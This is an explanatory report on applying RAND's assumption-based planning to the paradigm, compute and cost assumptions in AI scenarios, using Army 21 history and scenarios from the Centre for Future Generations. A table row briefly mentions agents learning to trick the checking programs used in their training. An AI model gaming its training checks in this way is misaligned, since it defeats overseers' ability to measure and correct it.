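# Assumption-based planning for the technical assumptions in AI scenarios

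## What assumption-based planning is, and what changes when it is applied to AI scenarios

Assumption-based planning is a method for testing a plan. A team lists what the plan takes for granted about the future, works out which of those assumptions could fail, and decides what to watch for and what to do about each one. James Dewar and Morlie Levin began developing it in 1987 at RAND, an American research organisation, to help the US Army plan decades ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) set out the method in five steps. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title is a fuller guide to carrying them out, based on work with all four US armed services, colleges and private companies.

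Assumption-based planning can also be applied to scenarios about advanced AI. A scenario is a story about how the world might develop, and AI scenarios usually depend on technical assumptions about how developers build AI systems, how many chips they can get, and what it costs to train and run a model. Authors often leave these assumptions unstated. But Dewar and Levin designed the method for plans, which someone intends to carry out. Anyone who applies it to scenarios, which nobody carries out, has to deal with that difference first.

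### The trouble with planning for one future

Before RAND's work, the Army's long-range planners extrapolated current trends into a most likely future world and planned for that world. Dewar and colleagues accept this method when that world has roughly a 50 per cent chance or better of occurring, and they think it was reasonable during the Cold War. After the Soviet empire collapsed, no single future was anywhere near that likely, so a detailed plan for any one of them would probably turn out wrong.

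Assumptions are most dangerous when planners no longer notice they are making them. The Army's operational concept long depended on heavy deployment in Europe. Several events could have ended that deployment: an invasion that overran the continent, a request from the Europeans to leave, a turn in American public opinion, or the disappearance of the Soviet threat. The last of these happened, and Dewar and colleagues concede that planners would not have picked it as the most plausible.

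Planners who recognise the uncertainty often put every known threat into one worst-case future and write a detailed plan for it, out to the last year they consider. The 1993 report's objection is that if one of those threats later fades, nobody can tell which parts of the plan to drop without planning all over again. Assumption-based planning keeps the assumptions separate and ties each warning sign and each action to one of them, so the team knows which actions to revisit when an assumption weakens or recovers. The results are not themselves a plan, and the organisation still needs an ordinary one for the case in which nothing fails.

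### The five steps

In this method, an assumption is an assertion, stated or unstated, about some characteristic of the future that a plan depends on. Dewar and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the definition, so planners list an assertion as an assumption even if they regard it as fact.

Most assumptions do not matter much to a plan. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes in the plan. The 1993 report called these assumptions "important", which is easy to misread, and Dewar switched to "load-bearing" in the 2002 book. For example, the Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to fight alongside allied forces, so the assumption that it would have allies was important in the everyday sense. But it was not load-bearing, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought a war alone.

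An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the planning horizon, the furthest date the exercise considers. Without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable, since anything can fail eventually. An event that could break an assumption is called an element of change. It has to differ from today's conditions, be plausible within the horizon and be relevant to the plan, but planners don't have to believe it will happen.

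The method then produces three outputs. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. A shaping action is something the organisation does now to keep the assumption from failing, or to make it fail if the organisation would welcome that. A hedging action is something it does now to be better prepared if the assumption fails anyway. Dewar illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging with a person who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Before the date, the person could shape by taking the car to a garage and hedge by asking a neighbour about borrowing theirs.

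| Step | What the team does | What comes out | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the assumptions, stated and unstated | A list of assumptions | A plan |
| 2 | Picks out those that are load-bearing and that an element of change could break within the horizon | Load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions, each with the ways it could fail | Step 1 |
| 3 | Defines signposts | Things to monitor, and someone to monitor them | Steps 1 and 2 |
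| 4 | Defines shaping actions | Things to do now to influence whether the assumption holds | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Imagines a world in which one assumption has failed and replans for it | Things to do now in case it fails | Steps 1 and 2 |

The table follows the 2002 book. In the 1993 version, the team already sorts for importance in step 1, but this does not change the result.

As the right-hand column shows, once a team has identified its vulnerable assumptions and how each could fail, it can do the remaining three steps in any order or all at once, despite their numbering. A team can use a signpost to detect that an assumption is weakening even if no response is ready. Replanning in step 5 starts by supposing that the assumption has already failed, so it doesn't matter there whether a signpost gave warning or a shaping action failed. The only dependence among these steps is in timing.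 A hedging action that would badly disrupt current operations may have to wait until a signpost gives clear evidence of trouble, in which case step 5 depends on step 3 for when to act, but not for what to do.

This structure lets a team stop early. Dewar and colleagues describe the steps as moving from how to think about the future towards what to do about it, and they found it useful in some organisations to stop after the second or third step and leave the rest to a leader with strong views. Step 5 is the one teams usually consider skipping because it takes the most labour, but Dewar and colleagues think it also does the most to reduce risk. The structure also means that mistakes in the first two steps affect all the later ones. If nobody lists an assumption, the team won't set a signpost for it or plan either kind of action.

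### The Army 21 exercise

RAND ran the first full trial of assumption-based planning in Army 21, the process the Army's Training and Doctrine Command used to examine its doctrine up to 30 years ahead.

The RAND team chose to test the September 1990 draft of AirLand Battle-Future, a concept for future operations. The Army's current doctrine was less suitable because changes in Eastern Europe and the war in the Persian Gulf had already made it out of date. The draft's authors had also just finished it and were available for questions. The team read the documents, identified about two dozen assumptions, and then agreed with the authors on a list of 23, of which 15 were explicit and 8 implicit.

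One of the implicit assumptions was that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. This was not stated anywhere in the concept. To show that the concept depended on it, an analyst had to find each place in the documents where operations relied on these weapons, work out how the concept would suffer without them, and notice that there was no provision for that case. The assumption was load-bearing because the concept would be in serious trouble if the weapons did not work. Dewar and colleagues print nine of the 23 assumptions on the list and judge, in retrospect, that only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important.

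For step 2, the team needed events that might break an assumption over the next 25 to 30 years. It used a Delphi, a procedure RAND had invented for collecting expert opinion over several rounds without letting a dominant person steer the group. Sixteen people began and 14 finished. All worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers on fellowships there. Each participant was asked to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, and having to guess the Army's roles, missions and operational concept. Before guessing, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, none of which could depend on the answer to another. In the first round, they wrote their questions alone. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and wrote ten new ones. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to the Army's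 concept.

The useful output of the exercise was the questions themselves. Each expert could ask only ten, so each question pointed to a change that the expert thought possible and relevant. Two of them concerned the long-range weapons. One was whether there had been substantial breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport technology, and the other was whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield.

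Matching questions to assumptions was a matter of discussion, and Dewar and colleagues admit that they had no systematic procedure for it. Four assumptions went forward, each with a world built around its failure:

- The Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability.
- The United States would have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility.
- The new concept would cover most of what the Army did.
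- American long-range weapons would be effective.

Training and Doctrine Command then ran a three-day workshop on the four worlds. The long-range weapons proved fairly easy to monitor. Signposts included demonstrations of technology to counter precision guidance or stealth, the fielding of such systems, and their spread to other countries. Because the time between a demonstration and a fielded system is roughly known, a demonstration would also indicate roughly when the assumption would weaken. A war in which the weapons plainly failed would be another signpost, but it would come too late as a warning. The participants had in mind the surprise that anti-tank weapons caused in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Dewar and colleagues see the possibility of such a surprise as a reason to start some hedging at once.

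The shaping action was to spend enough on research into countermeasures against precision guidance and stealth, and into ways of defeating those countermeasures. Dewar and colleagues grant that this may look obvious, but the exercise added a connection between this research spending and the soundness of the Army's whole doctrine.

The worked example of step 5 uses a different assumption, about the Army's role in global stability. In the world where that assumption fails, American dominance slowly fades and the United Nations takes over peacekeeping, calling on the US Navy and Air Force but using regional armies on land. The workshop participants redesigned the Army for that world, with a combat force of three to five divisions for use abroad, a large body of reservists for domestic assistance and training, and a group of active soldiers to train and maintain the reserves. They then asked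 which steps towards this design the Army should take immediately. On reflection, they preferred this world to their own, so they also looked for shaping actions to help bring it about.

According to Dewar's later account, identifying the dependence on a lead in long-range weapons led the Army to address that lead explicitly in its doctrine. Dewar helped develop the method and is recalling a success. He also dates the finding to 1987, though the 1993 report works from the 1990 draft.

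### From a plan to a scenario

An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes in a plan. This definition no longer clearly applies when the plan is replaced by a scenario. If a scenario has AI systems doing most AI research by 2030, and chip production then stalls, no organisation has to change anything merely because the scenario was wrong.

The tester can repair this in two ways. The first is to name a decision that relies on the scenario. Suppose a government agency has read the scenario and decided to finish building its capacity to test AI models by 2029. An assumption in the scenario is then load-bearing if its failure would change what the agency does or when. The second is to use the scenario's outcome instead of a decision. Here the outcome is the automation of AI research by 2030, so an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would move that date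 substantially or prevent the automation.

The two tests can give different lists. A stall in chip production that delayed automation from 2030 to 2033 would count heavily under the second test, but it might not count at all under the first if the agency needs its testing capacity for other reasons. The second test suits a reader who wants to know how sturdy a forecast is, and it is enough for the first three steps. At step 4, even an exercise that began with the outcome has to name somebody who will act, because shaping and hedging actions are by definition things that an organisation does, and what counts as shaping depends on what that organisation controls. A government can subsidise chip factories, while a charity that funds safety research probably has to take the supply of chips as given and hedge.

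RAND faced a milder form of the problem in the 1990s, when the Army asked it to test Force XXI, a programme to define the Army of the next century, while the plan was still incomplete. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) report that the team added a "rationalization" step, in which it tried to connect the document's assumptions about the future with the actions the document recommended. Naming the decision that relies on a scenario serves a similar purpose, because it supplies the half of the plan that the scenario leaves out.

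Not every scenario is specific enough to test. Dewar and colleagues got very little from applying the method to an early version of the Army's modernisation strategy, which was a ranked list of everything the Army would want if cost were no factor. The list covered almost any future, so it didn't depend on a particular one. Planners reveal their assumptions when a budget forces them to make hard choices. Specifying dates and quantities in an AI scenario requires similar choices, while stating only that AI will become very powerful at some point does not.

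Dewar's book also uses "scenario" for the short stories that a team writes in step 5 about a broken assumption. To avoid confusion, this report calls those stories "failed-assumption worlds". When assumption-based planning is used to test a scenario, a failed-assumption world is a variant of that scenario in which one premise fails.

People also work in the other direction, using a scenario to test the assumptions in a policy proposal. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario AI 2027, plays a proposal through a concrete scenario to find its hidden optimistic assumptions. A typical one is that countries which sign an agreement on AI safety will not look for ways to break out of it. An exercise on the scenario's own assumptions would come first, because a flaw in the scenario affects every proposal tested with it.

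### The technical assumptions at stake

Technical assumptions in AI scenarios concern the paradigm, compute or cost.

The paradigm is the dominant way of building capable AI. Developers currently train large neural networks, which are programs with billions or more adjustable numbers, on vast amounts of text and other data. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that scores well. A scenario may assume that this method keeps producing better models, or that another replaces it by a certain date.

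Training sets the model's adjustable numbers. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it a question or an AI agent takes a step in a task. The two overlap because reinforcement learning requires running the model many times during training.

Compute is the computing power used for training or inference, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The supply depends on how many chips factories produce, how fast the chips are and whether there is electricity to run them. Many chips can be used for either training or inference. A scenario with a giant training run and millions of busy AI agents in the same month may therefore count the same chips twice, unless its author has budgeted compute for both.

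Cost is what developers and users pay for training and inference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the largest training runs at between $100 million and $1 billion. Cost deserves its own heading because an assumption about it could fail even if the chips exist, since investors might be unwilling to pay for them.

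Scaling laws connect the three. They are measured regularities in how a model's performance improves with compute and data. A common form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the compute spent on training, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. The exponent b is small. With an illustrative value of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the part of the error above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. To get another reduction of the same proportion, the developer needs ten times more again. A scenario in which progress comes from scaling alone therefore needs compute to keep multiplying, and needs someone to keep paying for it. It also needs a further assumption, that lower error in predicting text goes on turning into ability at useful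 work, which the formula does not cover. Sarma and colleagues rate the continuation of scaling laws as a signal of only medium robustness, because it presumes that current paradigms and benchmarks continue.

### How far the method has reached AI

We know of no published set of AI scenarios that applies all five steps. In a review of methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level), Sarma and colleagues at RAND only propose the idea, writing that assumption-based planning "could supplement" the frameworks in use. The name also refers to an unrelated technique in computer science. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2018), a software agent makes a plan whose preconditions do not yet hold, and other agents may then make them true.

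Parts of the method are common, though. The Centre for Future Generations has published five AI scenarios, each with its own assumptions section, which corresponds to step 1. One of them, "Plateau", has AI reaching technical limits and is close to a failed-assumption world. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants face a crisis that is also a signpost on the way to a transformed world. That signpost marks a route into one future and gives participants something to respond to, whereas a signpost in assumption-based planning tracks a particular assumption.

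Work on preparedness comes closer to hedging. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures by which the United States could avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related defence method, which it says nobody has yet applied seriously to AI. It varies scenarios along three yes-or-no dimensions, giving eight for each class of threat, and examines which government capabilities would help in each. It recommends that governments repeat the process whenever conditions cross signposts agreed beforehand. Both papers look for actions that help across many futures, rather than starting from one assumption and working out what to do if it fails. A reader who comes to doubt a premise such as the growth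 of compute therefore cannot look up which measures depend on it.

The review by Sarma and colleagues comes closest to partly applying assumption-based planning. They openly state their main assumption that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, if at varying rates. They also list what could break it, including a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. They propose concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. These triggers would overturn the assumptions behind slower scenarios, so they do not test the assumption of continued progress. A separate table of indicators comes closer to testing it, since it includes the cost of training runs and whether capability still rises with compute. But Sarma and colleagues warn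 against treating the indicators as trip wires because, they say, AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. They value the table for structuring assessment rather than for committing anyone to a response. They say that a stall in progress would substantially alter the strategic landscape, but they do not develop that scenario.

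## Step 1: listing the technical assumptions in a scenario

In the first step, a team lists what the scenario assumes about paradigm, compute and cost. The scenario's authors will have stated some of these assumptions, left out others, and never noticed the rest. The team therefore needs a document worth searching and several methods for finding the assumptions.

### Choosing the document

Dewar and colleagues advise starting from a plan rather than an organisation's current operations, because a plan more often states its assumptions. Recent events may also have disproved an assumption behind current operations, and people then find it hard to think in the old terms. AI scenarios can have the same problem. If a scenario's early chapters have already turned out wrong, readers tend to argue about the errors, so the team should use the latest version or test only the part about events still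 to come.

RAND drew a second rule from its disappointing trial on the Army's modernisation strategy. It had tested a ranked wish list, the first stage of the Army Modernization Memorandum. Even the ranking was uninformative, because an army with unlimited money would buy every item. Staff later cut the list to fit a budget, and oversight agencies adjusted it. That version took a much narrower view of what would matter in the future, and Dewar and colleagues judged it ready for the method.

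Dewar and colleagues say that how close a plan is to implementation is a better guide than its level of detail to whether it is a good candidate for assumption-based planning. They also warn that planners rarely apply one set of criteria to all their trade-offs, so even a budgeted plan may contain conflicting assumptions.

An AI scenario resembles the wish list when it includes new compute but no one to pay for it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, studied how far training runs could grow by 2030. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates the largest run that each bottleneck, such as electric power, would allow. The study notes that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but it leaves a thorough analysis of that willingness out of its scope. That is reasonable for a study of what is feasible, but someone who uses the resulting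 training run as an event in a scenario has to specify who pays for it.

The choice of payer matters more now than it did a few years ago. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Past that point, further growth in spending needs borrowing, new investors or higher revenue, which can fail for different reasons. If the scenario doesn't specify which of these it relies on, the missing payer should be the first entry on the list.

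### What counts, and the four kinds

Teams tend to leave out assumptions that look like facts. For example, Dewar and colleagues treat the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks as a judgment, because the number came from indirect measurement.

The world's supply of AI compute is another such number. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch uses as a unit. How much of it was running depends on how long buyers take to install chips: about 16 million if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. An author who starts a scenario with 16 million is therefore also assuming a delay of about one quarter.

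Dewar and colleagues divide stated assumptions into directed and elected, and unstated assumptions into unrecognized and suppressed. The AI examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind | Who knows about it | Army example | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Everyone; a superior imposed it | NATO will still exist in 15 years | The sponsor tells the authors to leave out a war over Taiwan |
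| Elected | Everyone; the authors chose it | No major nuclear exchange will occur | The authors state that training compute keeps growing at its recent rate |
| Unrecognized | Nobody | The United States will have at least parity in long-range weapons | The authors treat "training" as one activity whose make-up never changes |
| Suppressed | The authors, who leave it out | There will still be a separate Army in 15 years | Authors at an AI company leave out that the company must keep raising money |

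How a team should look for an assumption depends on whether it is directed, suppressed or unrecognized. If the authors can't defend a directed assumption, the team should ask whoever imposed it. The authors know about a suppressed assumption but won't volunteer it. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether such an assumption should stay out of print, but they want planners to review it from time to time, in private if necessary. Authors can't name an unrecognized assumption when asked, so finding it takes patient questioning about particular events, or arithmetic.

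### Searching the text and asking the authors

The simplest way to find assumptions is to mark every "will" and every "must" in the text. *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), an anonymous summary of the 2002 book, describes this method. A "will" shows what the planners believe about the world, and a "must" shows what they believe about their own capabilities and constraints. The summary goes too far in calling every "will" a load-bearing assumption, because a marked sentence is only a candidate for one.

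This search also suits plans better than scenarios, which often use the present tense. The five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published in 2025 are written this way, so a search for "will" finds little in them. In CFG's *The future of AI*, the sentences to mark are those that report a change ("funding for massive data centres becomes harder to secure") or give a reason for one.

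A slower search takes each event in turn and asks what must be true for it to happen. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, developers train the largest public models of mid-2026 with well over 10²⁷ FLOP, even though an economic downturn has begun. For that to happen:

- chip factories and power companies must have supplied enough hardware and electricity;
- investors must have committed the money before the downturn;
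- the owners must have finished the data centres instead of cancelling them;
- at least one developer must have preferred a single huge run to many smaller ones, or to serving more customers.

CFG states that the data centres were already funded and under construction. It leaves the other conditions unstated, and the last is easy to miss because it concerns a choice. Dewar and colleagues found that statements of choice reveal more about assumptions than statements of quality do. An army that stresses offensive operations gives up some defence, presumably because of something it expects of the world. Promising soldiers of the highest quality involves no such trade-off, since no army sets out to produce bad ones. Likewise, a company in a scenario reveals more by putting most of its chips into one training run than by resolving to build powerful and safe AI.

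The team should then take its draft list to the authors, as RAND did in the Army 21 exercise. Dewar and colleagues also recommend consulting speeches, articles, testimony, earlier studies and remarks at meetings, which can help show that a document depends on an assumption it never mentions. *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase* (Iley and Bil, 2015) compares several methods for handling assumptions. In one, a risk-management procedure called Active Threat and Opportunity Management, the team reads the project's documents, then brings the stakeholders together and goes through a breakdown of the project, asking what people have taken for granted in each part. A scenario's dated chapters already provide such a breakdown.

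Working notes can include assumptions that the finished scenarios leave out. CFG explains that it began with 25 parameters and kept nine as the core of its scenarios. It set others aside as "upstream", meaning that they mostly act through one of the nine. These included a shortage of training data, limits on the supply of AI chips, a world recession and a disruption of chip production in Taiwan. They matter to someone testing technical assumptions, but CFG did not vary them systematically. It also left out the case in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse was more relevant to policy and it wanted fewer scenarios. CFG says this case is not unlikely, but someone who read only the scenarios could easily conclude that CFG had ruled it out.

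### Checking the numbers against each other

Arithmetic can expose an assumption that no single sentence contains. The following check is an illustration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives two growth rates that an author might carry forward: the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. Suppose that the largest training run and the world's total compute keep to these rates, and let s₀ be the run's share of a year's total compute at the start. After t years the share is

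s(t) = s₀ · (5 / 2.5)^t = s₀ · 2^t

The share doubles every year, so from a starting share of s₀ it reaches 100 per cent when 2^t = 1/s₀, or after t = ln(1/s₀) / ln 2 years. A run that starts at 5 per cent of all compute would need all of it after ln 20 / ln 2, or about 4.3 years. An author who uses both growth rates has assumed a rising share without stating it, even though each rate looks harmless alone.

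The limit arrives sooner in practice because no developer can have every chip. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch assumed that a company could gather only about 10 to 40 per cent of the existing supply of chips and data-centre power for one run. The table shows how the timing changes with the starting share and the growth of total compute, assuming the run's compute grows fivefold each year.

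| Starting share | Growth of total compute | Years until the run needs 40% | Years until it needs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 times a year | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 3 times a year | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 2.5 times a year | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 3 times a year | 7.2 | 9.0 |

The formula's inputs also need checking. The figure of 2.5 describes new chips sold, whereas a training run can use all the chips already installed. The difference is small here, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6 times in the year to November 2026. The starting share matters more, and 5 per cent is probably far too high. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training, and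 the rest to inference. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of the company's research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. Multiplying these shares gives 0.5 to 0.75 per cent of world compute for all of OpenAI's final runs in a year. This result is rough because the figures come from different years, but if a training run started with a share in that range, successive runs would take seven to eight years to grow to all of the world's AI compute.

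So a rising share can be plausible for several years. The team should still list it, because the chips have to come from research experiments, customers' inference or other developers. In CFG's "Big AI" scenario, demand for inference soars and pushes up chip prices while training runs keep growing, so training and inference compete for the same hardware.

Epoch ran a similar check on whole companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it, capital spending on AI would have to more than double each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. A scenario that assumes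 continued fourfold growth therefore also assumes that this spending can be funded, and that the extra economic growth arrives before the two companies' share of world compute can rise no further.

Another check is the length of frontier training runs, which Epoch AI found has been growing about 1.4 times a year and expects to reach a practical limit of roughly nine months around 2027. If total training compute grows 5 times a year while runs get 1.4 times longer, the computing power in use at any moment only has to grow about 3.6 times. Once runs stop getting longer, it has to grow the full 5 times for the compute trend to continue. An author who extends that trend past 2027 has assumed that developers will add chips faster than before.

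A scenario's numbers are sometimes plausible. In one ending of "Big AI", the leading developers' training runs are set to exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a 20-fold increase in about two and a half years, or 3.3 times a year, which is slower than the trend. The hardware requirement is plausible too. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy about a million H100s for nine months. Epoch estimates that the largest known data centre already has the equivalent of 1.5 million. CFG's figure therefore doesn't depend on an unstated jump in chip supply, but it does assume that a company would be willing to commit a site of that size to one run for more than half a year.

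### Sorting and sharpening the printed assumptions

CFG lists four baseline assumptions for each scenario, which a tester can use as a starting point. The table shortens and sorts the assumptions for "Plateau" and "Big AI".

| Scenario | Printed assumption | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Once models have used up the good text on the internet, more compute brings sharply smaller gains, and synthetic data does not make up for it | Paradigm |
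| Plateau | Agents fail at long tasks, because their training relies on checking programs that they learn to trick | Paradigm |
| Plateau | Businesses take years to fit AI into complex processes | Not technical, but affects cost through revenue |
| Plateau | Investors stop paying for very large training facilities | Cost |
| Big AI | Agents that "think" for longer transform whole sectors but still need human oversight | Paradigm |
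| Big AI | Compute becomes the main determinant of capability, and the United States keeps control of the chip supply | Compute |
| Big AI | Liability and investors push developers to stop releasing their best models openly | Not technical |
| Big AI | Training costs billions, which keeps newcomers out | Cost |

Sorting the assumptions shows which ones a scenario has failed to list. "Plateau" has no entry for compute and mentions its growth only in a phrase about capabilities hitting a ceiling "despite massive increases in computing power". Yet the scenario depends on that growth, because if compute had stopped growing, nobody could tell whether the method had reached its limit. "Big AI" omits the cost of inference. A model that thinks for longer uses more inference on every task, so the scenario works only if customers will pay for the extra computation or if it becomes cheap.

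Most of the printed assumptions are also too vague to fail. Take the first one in "Plateau". It combines a claim about data with a claim about returns, and the two could fail separately. For the data, CFG's working notes supply a number: they count the shortage as overcome if developers increase the amount of useful, high-quality text at least fivefold. CFG gives no date there, but in the storyline the shortage is still holding companies back in late 2026. The rewritten claim could read:

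*Before January 2027, no developer finds a method that multiplies the stock of useful, high-quality text by five or more.*

For the returns, the tester needs a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A plateau ought at least to fall below the slower rate:

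*During 2027, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than 6 points.*

"The funding well runs dry" can be rewritten in the same way. In the storyline, a general investment drought is keeping companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. With that date attached, the assumption has already failed. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the year's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, and sales of computing power have gone on growing since. Anyone who wants to keep the scenario in use has to move the date and commit to it:

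*Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together make less capital investment in 2027 than in 2026.*

A tester who picks a strict threshold when rewriting an assumption can make any scenario look fragile. CFG, for example, never wrote "6 points" or named the five companies in its assumption. The scenario's authors should see the rewritten claims and have a chance to correct them. If they reject a number, they usually have to offer another, and the team learns something about what the scenario requires.

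### Reasoning models and the assumption few had listed

Until late 2024, many forecasts assumed that AI would improve mainly through larger pre-training runs, though few people had written this assumption down. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after it, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. At that ratio, "more training compute" and "more pre-training" meant almost the same thing, so forecasters had little reason to separate them.

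In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed with R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost very little because post-training was so small. In Epoch's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new techniques match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. The estimate excludes the cost of experiments, which rose.

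The effect on forecasts was large. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, so anyone extending the pattern would have expected GPT-5 to use about 100 times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks.

The broader assumption that more compute gives better models held, but the narrower one about where developers would use it failed. The new pattern also had a limit. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would catch up in eight months, and further growth would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch therefore expected training compute to start rising again with GPT-6.

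A team could have found this assumption before September 2024 by asking what "training compute" consisted of and whether the proportions had to stay fixed. The same questions apply to any total in a scenario. Total compute includes training, experiments and inference, and total cost includes chips, buildings, power and salaries. An author who projects only the total assumes that the mix will not change in a way that matters.

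The old assumption can also remain in parts of a scenario that nobody thought to update. CFG's printed assumptions for "Big AI" take reasoning into account, but in both endings of that scenario, the United States restricts the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a threshold works only if training compute is a good guide to capability. If reasoning techniques give the same performance for a tenth of the training compute, a model just under the threshold could match an older type of model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP without being restricted.

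No team can know that its list is complete. Dewar and colleagues recommend including too much rather than too little. They regard 2,000 assumptions as clearly too many, but since ranking comes in the next step, they would cut a long list only in extreme circumstances and with the approval of the organisation's leaders. They worry less about missing an assumption in one round, because later rounds add to the same list. An Army planning team could wait until the next round to add a missing assumption, but in AI the assumption may fail before the first round is over. CFG began its project in August 2024, the month before the first reasoning models appeared, and had to keep revising its scenarios for developments in the field until April 2025.

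## Step 2: finding which assumptions are load-bearing and vulnerable

Step 1 may produce dozens of assumptions, most of which are not worth further work. In step 2, the team keeps those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. It tests for each property separately, because a team that judges them together can easily drop an assumption that seems safe before working out what would happen if it failed.

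The example is again the scenario in which AI systems do most AI research by 2030. The government agency that relies on this scenario plans to finish building its capacity to test AI models by 2029, and the planning horizon is the end of 2030.

### The load test and the vulnerability test

To test whether an assumption is load-bearing, the team supposes that it is false, keeps the rest of the scenario the same, and works forward to see whether the outcome or the decision changes. How likely the assumption is to fail does not matter yet.

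The team has to define the outcome exactly before it negates any assumptions. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, which is more than most technical assumptions could. If a team starts with "AI does most AI research" and gradually shifts to "AI transforms the economy", it will attribute a delay to an assumption when the change in definition caused it.

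To test whether an assumption is vulnerable, someone names an event that would break it, and the team judges whether that event could plausibly happen before the horizon. The event must be specific, such as "investors refuse to fund the 2028 data centres" rather than "the trend might not last". Dewar and colleagues warn that technologists often underestimate how quickly change can come, and they also warn against dismissing a change as irrelevant. Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity with little bearing on their trade, and lost their dominance to Japan.

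Listing assumptions requires knowing the plan, but Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better at naming events that could make them fail. For an AI scenario, an electricity planner or a bond analyst might think of failures that a machine-learning researcher would miss. The team should write down every plausible event for each assumption, because each event may need its own signpost.

Some assumptions meet only one of the two conditions. A scenario with millions of AI agents would fail if developers could not copy a trained model cheaply, but it is hard to think of anything that would make software expensive to copy before 2031. That assumption is load-bearing but not vulnerable, so the team can set it aside.

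An assumption can also matter greatly to the people who made it without being load-bearing, as the Army's assumption about fighting alongside allies did. The exact year in an AI forecast is often an assumption of this kind. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The following spring, the AI Futures Project revised inputs to its model towards earlier dates because AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected. Sarma and colleagues call the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence" for decision-makers.

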